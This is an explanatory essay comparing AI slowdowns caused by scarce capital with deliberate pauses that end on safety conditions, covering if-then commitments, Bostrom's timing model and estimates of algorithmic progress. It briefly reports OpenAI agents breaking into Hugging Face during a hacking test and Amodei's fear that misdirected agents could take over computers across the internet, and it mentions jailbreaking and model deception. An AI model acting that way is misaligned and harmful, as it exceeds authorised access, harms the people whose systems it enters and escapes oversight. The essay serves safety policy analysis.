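# AI slowdowns caused by lack of capital compared with pauses that end on safety conditions

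## What starts and what ends each kind of slowdown

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their progress can slow for lack of money, when investors and lenders hold back or ask for a higher return. It can also slow when a developer or a government stops some of the work until the risks are under better control. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work over safety concerns. From October that year, a fall in AI shares raised doubts about who would pay for the next round of data centres. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) linked the fall to worry about debt-funded expansion.

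Both kinds of slowdown delay new models, but what has to happen before work picks up again depends on which part of the process is held up.

### From capital to new models

Most of the money buys computing capacity, or compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. Anthropic's largest expense in the first half of 2026 was compute and infrastructure, which cost $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), an account of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public. OpenAI's data centre power rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI computing, indicates that OpenAI had roughly 17 times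 as much computing capacity after those two years. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent most of it from large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI computing capacity often bought with borrowed money.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion research compute budget in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies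 and the error bars are wide, but the pattern fits GPT-5. Its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* judges that its development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more.

A developer short of money could keep funding its next flagship training run but cut the experiments around it and the researchers who design them. The damage would then appear one or two models later.

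As spending on AI infrastructure has grown, even the richest cloud companies have become unable to cover it comfortably from their own income. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion. The Information reports his figure along with the warning that such infrastructure can take years to finance and build. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow turned negative during the year at most of the large American cloud providers, with debt increasingly filling the gap.

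Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one such purchase was financed. Anthropic committed to leasing more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for five years. A company set up for this one transaction then arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, with the equipment as collateral, to buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and repay the loans. Broadcom, a supplier that earns more as more of these chips go into use, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest group of lenders with that protection accepted 5.75 per cent interest. Lenders without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5 per cent. The money is paid out in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. Separate loans of about $15.2 billion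 pay for the buildings at five sites.

Lenders in this chain have to judge whether Anthropic will keep paying, and how much the chips will sell for if it doesn't. The danger a model poses matters to them only to the extent that it threatens repayment, for instance through new regulation. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much of it their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, so the arrangement depends on forecasts by both lenders and developers.

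A **finance-driven slowdown** is a fall in the pace of AI development caused by scarce or costly capital. It ends when funding recovers, whether or not anyone has inspected a model or approved a safeguard. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, before the market fell, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, so the concern that it might become one is recent.

A capital shortage would affect developers unevenly and with a delay. Equipment already under contract would presumably keep arriving for a while after new lending stopped, and capacity that nobody ordered during the shortage would still be missing for some time after funding returned. Some developers also have large cash reserves. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June 2026. That would cover more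 than six years of compute at the first-half rate of spending, but this spending had nearly quadrupled in twelve months and is expected to keep rising. A fall in total AI investment also would not translate directly into a fall at the frontier, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

### A pause with a minimum length: the 2023 open letter

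Discussions of deliberate pauses often fail to distinguish what starts a pause from what ends it. The **trigger** is the event or measurement that starts the pause. The **exit condition** is what must be true before anyone lifts the pause or relaxes a limit. A **time-limited pause** has an end date instead of an exit condition, so work resumes on that date whatever the developers have achieved by then.

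The best-known proposal of this sort is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter, which eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "for at least 6 months". It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

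The signatories called for a pause because of a general judgement, not a specific test result, that developers were racing to build systems they could neither understand nor reliably control. They set the limit at GPT-4, a model already on the market, but did not say how anyone would tell that a new system was "more powerful". Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which came out nine days later and did not claim to speak for the signatories, suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation in a training run. Other research and the use of existing products could continue.

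Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, liability rules, tracking of large pools of compute and public funding for safety research.

The letter gives much less detail about when training could resume. "At least" sets a minimum length for the pause but no maximum, so the letter does not quite fit the definition of a time-limited pause. But it does not state what would have to be true for training to restart after the sixth month. The closest it comes is an earlier general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. A reader could take that as an exit condition,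 with the safety protocols as the means of meeting it, but the letter never makes that connection or names anyone who would decide whether the confidence was justified.

The institute's later wording suggests a pause of fixed length. In its answers to questions, it describes a pause "for 6 months", without the "at least", and concedes that the governance measures would undoubtedly take longer. It hoped that a pause would build political will for them. When the six months were up, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), whose title implies that the call itself had lapsed.

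Two years later, the Future of Life Institute set different terms in its 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no set end date, that should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

### A pause with a condition: Karnofsky's example

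A **conditional pause** is a deliberate halt or limit on AI development, meant to last until stated safety conditions are met. Most of the conditional pauses companies have promised come from **if-then commitments**, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay its work if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in 2024 with one extended example. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and through her has a financial stake in Anthropic and OpenAI.

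*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses chemical and biological weapons as its example. Few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky therefore picks as a "tripwire" the ability to interactively guide a malicious person to the point where an attempt to produce and release a catastrophically damaging weapon has a substantial chance of success. He suggests more than 10 per cent as one reading of "substantial". He imagines someone with a college education, no deep experience in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

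Next the developer has to find out how close a model is to the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give one group of such people the model and basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and count how many in each group succeed. No one can run that, since success would mean a released weapon. Karnofsky works down from there to cheaper substitutes:

- laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen;
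- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI adviser over a chat channel, to learn which steps people most need help with;
- written questions on chemistry and biology, which were the usual method in 2024.

A model that does badly on the easy question tests is probably no substitute for an expert, but doing well on them doesn't show that a model could coach a novice through months of laboratory work. Once models pass these tests, developers need harder ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later described one possibility, called "limit evals", in which the model would have to walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can also underestimate a model by missing an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out. For these reasons Karnofsky allows for a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when results suggest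 that the tripwire is near, not only when a model has plainly crossed it.

Two safeguards then become compulsory. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are needed because users can "jailbreak" a model, using certain patterns of dialogue to get past its refusals, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training.

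A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not deploy or even store such a model "until it can implement them". Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear. The pause ends when the developer can implement the safeguards. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the scheme as halting development or deployment until the mitigations are in place.

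The start of the pause depends on what the model can do, while the end depends mainly on the defences around it. The model may well be as capable when work resumes as when work stopped, though one possible safeguard, removing dangerous knowledge from the model, would change the model itself. To test the defence against misuse, Karnofsky proposes a red team, a group that tries to get dangerous help from the model and certifies the protection only if the attempt fails. For the defence against theft, he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the security needed against different kinds of thief.

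No pause is needed if the safeguards are ready before the model is. Karnofsky presents this as the hoped-for case, since a company that makes the commitment knows years ahead what it has to build. There is no limit on how long a pause could last if the safeguards are late, and he describes reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open problem that might not be solved within any particular time.

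The commitment also doesn't restrict other work. *RSPs are pauses done right* praises responsible scaling policies (one of the names for company policies built on if-then commitments) for taking effect only when a model has capabilities relevant to the harm in question. Company policies in 2024 differed in what they restricted and when. OpenAI's stopped deployment at one level of remaining risk and further development only at a higher one. Google DeepMind's allowed for either a hold on deployment or development, or "additional protocols" instead.

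A pause can also end for a reason unrelated to safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that early voluntary commitments may contain an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. A second paper, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), describes these commitments as early drafts for companies to try out and revise, so their terms can also change. It contrasts them with proposals to delay AI development until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance, a condition that Karnofsky thinks could take decades to meet.

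| | Finance-driven slowdown | Time-limited pause | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts it** | Investors and lenders hold back or charge more | A decision to stop; in 2023, a proposal based on a general judgement of risk | Evidence that a model has, or is close to, a named capability |
| **What ends it** | Funding recovers | A set date; the 2023 letter gave only a minimum of six months | The required safeguards are in place, unless an escape clause applies first |
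| **Who decides** | Many investors and lenders, each judging their own return | Developers by agreement, or governments by moratorium | The developer, under a voluntary commitment; a regulator, if the commitment becomes law |
| **Whom it binds** | Companies that need outside capital, those with small reserves first | Everyone covered by the agreement or order; the letter asked for all key actors | Developers that have made the commitment or fall under the law |
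| **What work continues** | Whatever cash in hand and signed contracts still pay for | Under the letter, safety work, other research and the use of existing systems | Work on the safeguards and on models well short of the tripwire |

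## The arguments over whether delay alone helps safety

Some people who worry about AI would welcome either a slowdown caused by lack of capital or a pause that ends on safety conditions, because they think any extra time helps. Others think delay does little good unless something improves in the meantime, and a few expect a funding slump to leave the world less prepared.

### A crash as a brake and a political opening

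Research into making AI safe takes years, and so does writing laws and setting up agencies to enforce them. If dangerous systems arrive later, more of that work will be done, whatever caused the delay. A shortage of capital also has an advantage over an agreed pause, because it can hold back competing companies without any of them having to trust the others.

Remmelt, a campaigner who wants tight restrictions on AI companies, adds a political argument. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written soon after OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, he predicts that executives short of funds will struggle to resist organised efforts to restrict their companies. He expects journalists to turn on the companies and the public to be angry about the wasted money. Artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes already have complaints, and he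 thinks a coalition of such groups could win rules that the industry would block in a boom, including limits on compute, worker protections and product liability.

As he sees it, a market crash could give campaigners their chance before anyone is hurt. The alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an accident or near-catastrophe that alarms people into acting. Nobody knows when one will come, and a convincing one would mean that models were already powerful. Companies might still raise money afterwards for supposedly safer versions. He also doubts that governments would react sensibly, citing gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which continued after people suspected it had caused a catastrophe.

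Crashes have led to new rules before. The historian Margaret O'Mara, interviewed for Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, points to the "regulatory guardrails" that Franklin Roosevelt created after the Great Depression. But the best known of these covered banks and share trading, where the losses had occurred. A crash in AI shares could just as easily lead to rules on lending to data centres and none on training models.

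A crash would also leave existing chips available for use. One reader of Remmelt's post pointed out that AI companies can cut training and research spending at short notice, while the owners of data centres need years of use to recover their costs. A slump would therefore hurt cloud companies most and make computing cheap, which might leave the developers no worse off. Remmelt accepted this and said developers could scale back research, keep selling existing products at lower cost and wait until investors returned. He also worried that researchers with cheap computing and less pressure to release products would invent more efficient kinds of model. He concluded that a crash would not be enough without an organised movement to make use of it.

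Transformer says a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), but that a company with plenty of cash could buy computing capacity very cheaply and speed up. This weakens the claim that a capital shortage slows every company, since it may help a richer rival.

The slowdown could also come late, since equipment already on order would keep arriving. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agrees that a large and lasting fall in computing investment would slow AI a great deal. But he thinks a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances could have brought investors back by then. He adds that a fall in share prices is now more likely to reduce investment than when he first considered the question, because more of the money is borrowed.

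### What a slump could cost safety

Much of the money for independent AI safety work comes from people whose wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Todd's examples are Good Ventures, a foundation he believes still held investments in Meta, and donors with stakes in Anthropic. If AI shares crashed, other speculative investments would probably fall too, and donors' capital could halve. Safety organisations would then have to cut projects when the slowdown was supposed to give them more time.

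Todd thinks a crash would have a partly offsetting benefit, since it would probably also mean that dangerous systems were further away. He guessed that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might push his estimate of transformative AI's arrival back by a couple of years. Whether that delay would make up for the cuts depends on how much safety work survives them. A donor could guard against the cuts by holding assets that do well when AI shares fall, but would then have less money if AI progress turned out to be fast.

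A crash could also make warnings about AI less believable, even though share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Bubble Politics* that this could happen because investors have put money into AI futures that cannot all come true. Some data centre projects assume that a few countries will run AI models for the whole world, while others assume that every country will want its own capacity. When one of these bets fails, nervous investors may sell much more widely. Leicht expects leading developers to keep making progress because much of their computing power is already on the way.

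Policymakers might treat a crash in AI share prices as evidence about the technology itself. According to Leicht, specialists in advanced AI gained their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, so a crash would look like proof that they were wrong. Proposals on catastrophic risk are especially vulnerable because many politicians on the American right dislike regulation, and many on the left distrust the claim, associated with Silicon Valley, that AI will soon transform the world. Leicht advises advocates to keep quiet during a crash and return when discussion picks up again. He allows that a small crash could be useful if it moved attention from consumer products to risks inside the companies, such as those from models that developers use internally before release.

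Remmelt also expects scepticism about AI to peak in a slump and people to ridicule talk of powerful AI. But he wants campaigners to build support on other grounds, such as jobs or deepfakes, while Leicht regards populist anger at AI as a threat to good policy. They mainly disagree about whether broad restrictions passed for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk would reduce that risk anyway. A cap on compute probably would, but a ban on scraping websites for training data might only raise costs.

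Leicht wrote soon after the release of GPT-5, when the case for worrying about AI relied heavily on predictions. There is now more evidence for it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The break-in is no less alarming when share prices fall, although it may get less attention.

The remaining worry is that China would benefit. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes American companies raising prices, laying off staff and turning to defence contracts after a crash. Chinese developers, with state money and cheaper models that anyone can download, would then win customers across the developing world, and agreement on international rules would become harder. Part of the argument depends on language models having reached a plateau, which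 later evidence contradicts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that in late 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

Chatham House is also mostly concerned with whose products the world adopts. China could lead in adoption and still be behind in the most capable models. To take the lead in capability, Chinese developers would need enough advanced chips as well as money, and a slump in American AI shares doesn't by itself provide either.

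### What a condition adds

When funding returns after a slump, developers have the same commercial reasons to hurry as before, and computing may be cheaper. If nobody has used the slump to pass a law or make models easier to control, the risk is no lower than when it began. This is the central argument for conditional pauses. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes banning training runs above a compute threshold until developers can show that the resulting models lack dangerous capabilities or are otherwise safe.

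A safety condition also changes companies' incentives while they wait. A developer in a conditional pause must complete the safety work before it can resume, whereas a developer in a slump must convince investors that it will make money. The need to convince investors could, for example, lead to the turn towards weapons and intelligence contracts that Chatham House predicts.

Delay can help even without a safety condition. During a funding slump, universities, charities and government institutes would still do some research, and legislators could still pass laws. The risk might well be lower by the time funding recovered, but nobody would have to check that it was before development sped up again. A pause with a safety condition may achieve little more than a slump of the same length if a company can meet the condition formally without reducing the risk, or drop it when a rival gets ahead.

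### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports a slower pace but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Anthropic has a good deal of money at stake, having raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public earlier that month.

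His worry about authoritarian states depends on how quickly a lead could disappear. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a year-long halt by American companies alone could erase their whole lead.

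Amodei still wants to slow down, for two reasons he set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, equally misdirected but more capable, could take over computers across the internet. Under his proposal, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

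Amodei's proposal is closer in practice to a conditional pause than his language suggests. One of the laws he proposes is an if-then commitment that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The pause he rejects is a halt to the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers each of the three reasons. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier itself, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. He considers the appeal to benefits an assertion. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how Amodei would find out in time to stop if he were wrong. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that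 included every relevant party. If he would, that would show that he mainly objects to stopping alone. If he would not, his case against a pause has to rest on the benefits and his confidence in safety, not on China.

Some of these objections go back to a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research (getting AI systems to act as people intend) depends on feedback from real models, and that a pause would restrict researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She also expected a pause to make a sudden jump in capability more likely later and to drive development underground or into countries with looser rules. Matthew Barnett worried in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a general call for a pause could lead to a permanent one, which he thought would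 be much worse than a brief halt.

Belrose's point about feedback is somewhat weaker now, because researchers have much better models to study. The exit condition partly answers Barnett's objection, though a pause would still be indefinite if nobody could meet the condition. Belrose's warning that work would move elsewhere has no such answer, and Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is a version of that warning.

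### What safety research needs

Safety research needs skilled staff, computing power and access to capable models as well as time, and a delay can increase one of these while reducing another.

Some work is hard to speed up with money. Legislators have to debate a bill, regulators have to hire people, and the public has to decide what it wants from the technology. A funding slump and a pause both give them time to do this.

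Staff are easier to lose. Many safety researchers work for the developers and are paid from the same funds as the rest of the company, while outside groups depend on the donors whom Todd describes. In a deliberate slowdown, a company can move staff into safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, including people who had led work on capabilities. A shortage of capital does not encourage such a move, except perhaps by leaving staff with less capability work to do.

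Safety researchers need computing power to train experimental models, run tests and search for failures. After a funding crash they might rent it more cheaply, but so might the people building more powerful systems. Safety experiments at a developer that was cutting research costs would have to compete with work expected to bring in revenue sooner.

The same delay may be worth more at one time than another, mainly because its value depends on whether researchers have capable models to study. Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares studying their alignment problems to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, and believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk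 if developers used that time for alignment research.

The argument that safety work has to wait for more capable models applies mainly to technical research. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter was also meant to allow time to set up regulators, auditing and liability rules, none of which required a more capable model. A six-month pause in 2023 might have produced little alignment research but still put some of these measures in place sooner.

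### Bostrom's model of when to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a mathematical model to ask when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if they care about how long and how well they live. The model leaves out future generations and assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent most deaths from ageing and disease.

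In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, the yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at about 33 per cent.

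Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research lowers the danger. With 40 years of remaining life expectancy, about 2.5 per cent of people die during each year of waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and each year of research cuts the remaining chance by a tenth. The first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which outweighs the deaths that year. If the chance starts at 10 per cent, the same research lowers it by one point, and the deaths outweigh the gain. Starting from 50 per cent, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about nine years, when the chance would be roughly 19 per cent.

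For most starting values, Bostrom finds that the best delay is zero or a single-digit number of years. The delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because fast progress soon reduces the danger and slow progress means that waiting achieves little. If the danger is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. The best delay is somewhat longer for people who are averse to risking their lives, while those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch.

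A later version drops the assumption that safety research always moves at the same speed. Bostrom divides the period into phases, according to what researchers can study:

| Phase | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Before AGI is ready to deploy** | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate, because researchers have only earlier systems to work with |
| **2a. Just after it is ready** | Weeks to months | Very fast, because they can examine the actual system |
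| **2b** | About a year | Fast, with help from advanced AI tools |
| **2c** | Several years | Similar to Phase 1, as the easier problems run out |
| **2d** | Indefinite | Very slow |

In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once AGI is ready but before anyone deploys it widely. If people can also choose the speed of Phase 1, it is sometimes best to speed it up to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. In those cases a slump before AGI is a disadvantage, because it prolongs the phase in which a year of waiting improves safety less. Bostrom also warns that nearly finished AGI could make the wait more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

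These phases are assumptions. Bostrom gives all of Phase 1 a single moderate rate of progress, whereas Amodei's comparison of 2023 with 2026 implies that the rate rises as models improve. If Amodei is right, a two-year slump beginning in late 2026 could help alignment research considerably more than the same slump in 2023, provided that the researchers kept their jobs. But lenders don't decide when to withdraw based on how useful current models are for alignment research, so a finance-driven slowdown would come at a useful stage only by luck.

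Bostrom's final version comes closest to a conditional pause. At the start, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Each time research cuts that chance by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining chance of causing a catastrophe. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance, but they can identify the most dangerous systems.

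Decision-makers who use safety tests can launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This gives better expected results than waiting without tests, because it avoids some needless delay and some reckless launches. Neither a six-month halt nor a funding slump adjusts its length to test results. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

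Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the model as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Another critic, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, called the calculation close to irrelevant for policy and predicted that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he offers the focus on existing people as one part of a larger judgement, not as the correct view all things considered. Counting future generations as well makes extinction a greater loss, so a longer wait can be acceptable. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

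## Estimates of how much progress a slowdown costs and how fast it returns

A year without new computing capacity would probably delay AI by less than a year, because developers also learn to get more out of the capacity they have. The length of the delay depends on how quickly their methods improve, which researchers can measure only roughly, and whether they keep improving when experiments become harder to pay for. Developers may also make up some of the lost time once the slowdown ends.

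### Effective compute and a worked example

A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more computation, or by finding better algorithms and data that achieve more with the same computation. **Effective compute** combines the two by multiplying the training computation by the gain in efficiency. If a developer doubles the computation and a new method halves the amount needed to reach any given level of performance, effective compute quadruples.

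Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grows 15x. Now suppose that training compute stands still for 12 months at every frontier developer while algorithms keep their pace. Effective compute then rises 3x that year instead of 15x. Because these gains multiply from one year to the next, the comparison has to use logarithms:

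ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 = 0.41

The developers make about 41 per cent of a normal year's progress and end the year roughly seven months behind.

If algorithms improve 6x a year, a normal year brings a 30x gain, and algorithms alone provide 53 per cent of that progress on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 30). The delay is then a little under six months. But algorithms may slow down too, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas. If the 3x rate falls by half on a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows only about 1.7x during the year. Progress drops to 20 per cent of normal, and the delay is nearly ten months.

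These figures assume that capability depends only on effective compute, and that compute later grows at its old rate without catching up. They also assume that compute growth stops completely, which a funding slump is unlikely to cause. Epoch AI points out that even flat capital spending would add to the stock of chips for years. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that developers whose total capacity was growing more slowly could still expand training compute 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that capacity. A slump would have to be deep or long to delay progress by seven months in a year, whereas a cap on training compute could stop growth from the day it took effect.

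### How fast algorithms improve

The growth rate of compute is the more certain of the two inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. Using another value in that interval changes the seven-month delay by less than half a month. The estimate's main weakness is that there is little data on the companies' unpublished training runs since early 2025.

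Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, lists three well-known figures, all between about 3x and 4x a year, one of which is a guess by Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x. Other methods produce estimates far outside that range.

One common method is to measure how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The other is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Both need training figures that companies often keep secret, and a few unusual cases can distort the result. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would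 fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

The lowest estimate, about 1.6x a year when training data and model size stay the same, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, get 3.5x from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, estimates 6x, though Ho's own best guess is 10x. The highest estimate, about 60x, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI.

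The last column below applies the formula from the worked example, with compute normally growing 5x a year and algorithms unaffected by the freeze.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Delay from a 12-month compute freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | none given | 9 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x to 37x | 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2x to 50x | 6 months |
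| Ho's guess, for Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | 5 months |
| MIRI | 60x | not compared here | 3 months |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data, while most of the others miss much of what developers gain by refining a model after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal Anthropic estimate that such refinement adds another 3x a year. MIRI's figure measures how little computation later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. A developer that is behind can train on the output of a stronger model, which saves much computation but doesn't help the leader go further. The high figures are therefore probably a better guide to how fast developers that are behind could catch up during a pause that didn't cover them than to how fast the frontier would move.

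*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most gains in algorithmic efficiency to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this pattern holds at the frontier, much of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on scale, and a freeze in compute would stop that part as well. But the experiments were tiny, and the conclusion about large models extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude.

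Better data is the other candidate. Ho observes that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A funding slump would put that spending at risk, along with experiments and hiring. A cap on the size of training runs would not restrict it and might even encourage it. So the ten-month version of the example probably fits a slump better, and the six- or seven-month version fits a cap, unless the developer also moves its researchers to safety work.

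### A forecast under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tie algorithmic progress much more closely to compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, which includes training and experiments, grew exponentially at nearly the same rate over much the same period.

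Their model starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute. They then treat algorithmic progress as a search for ideas, limited by the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Both sources of progress then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

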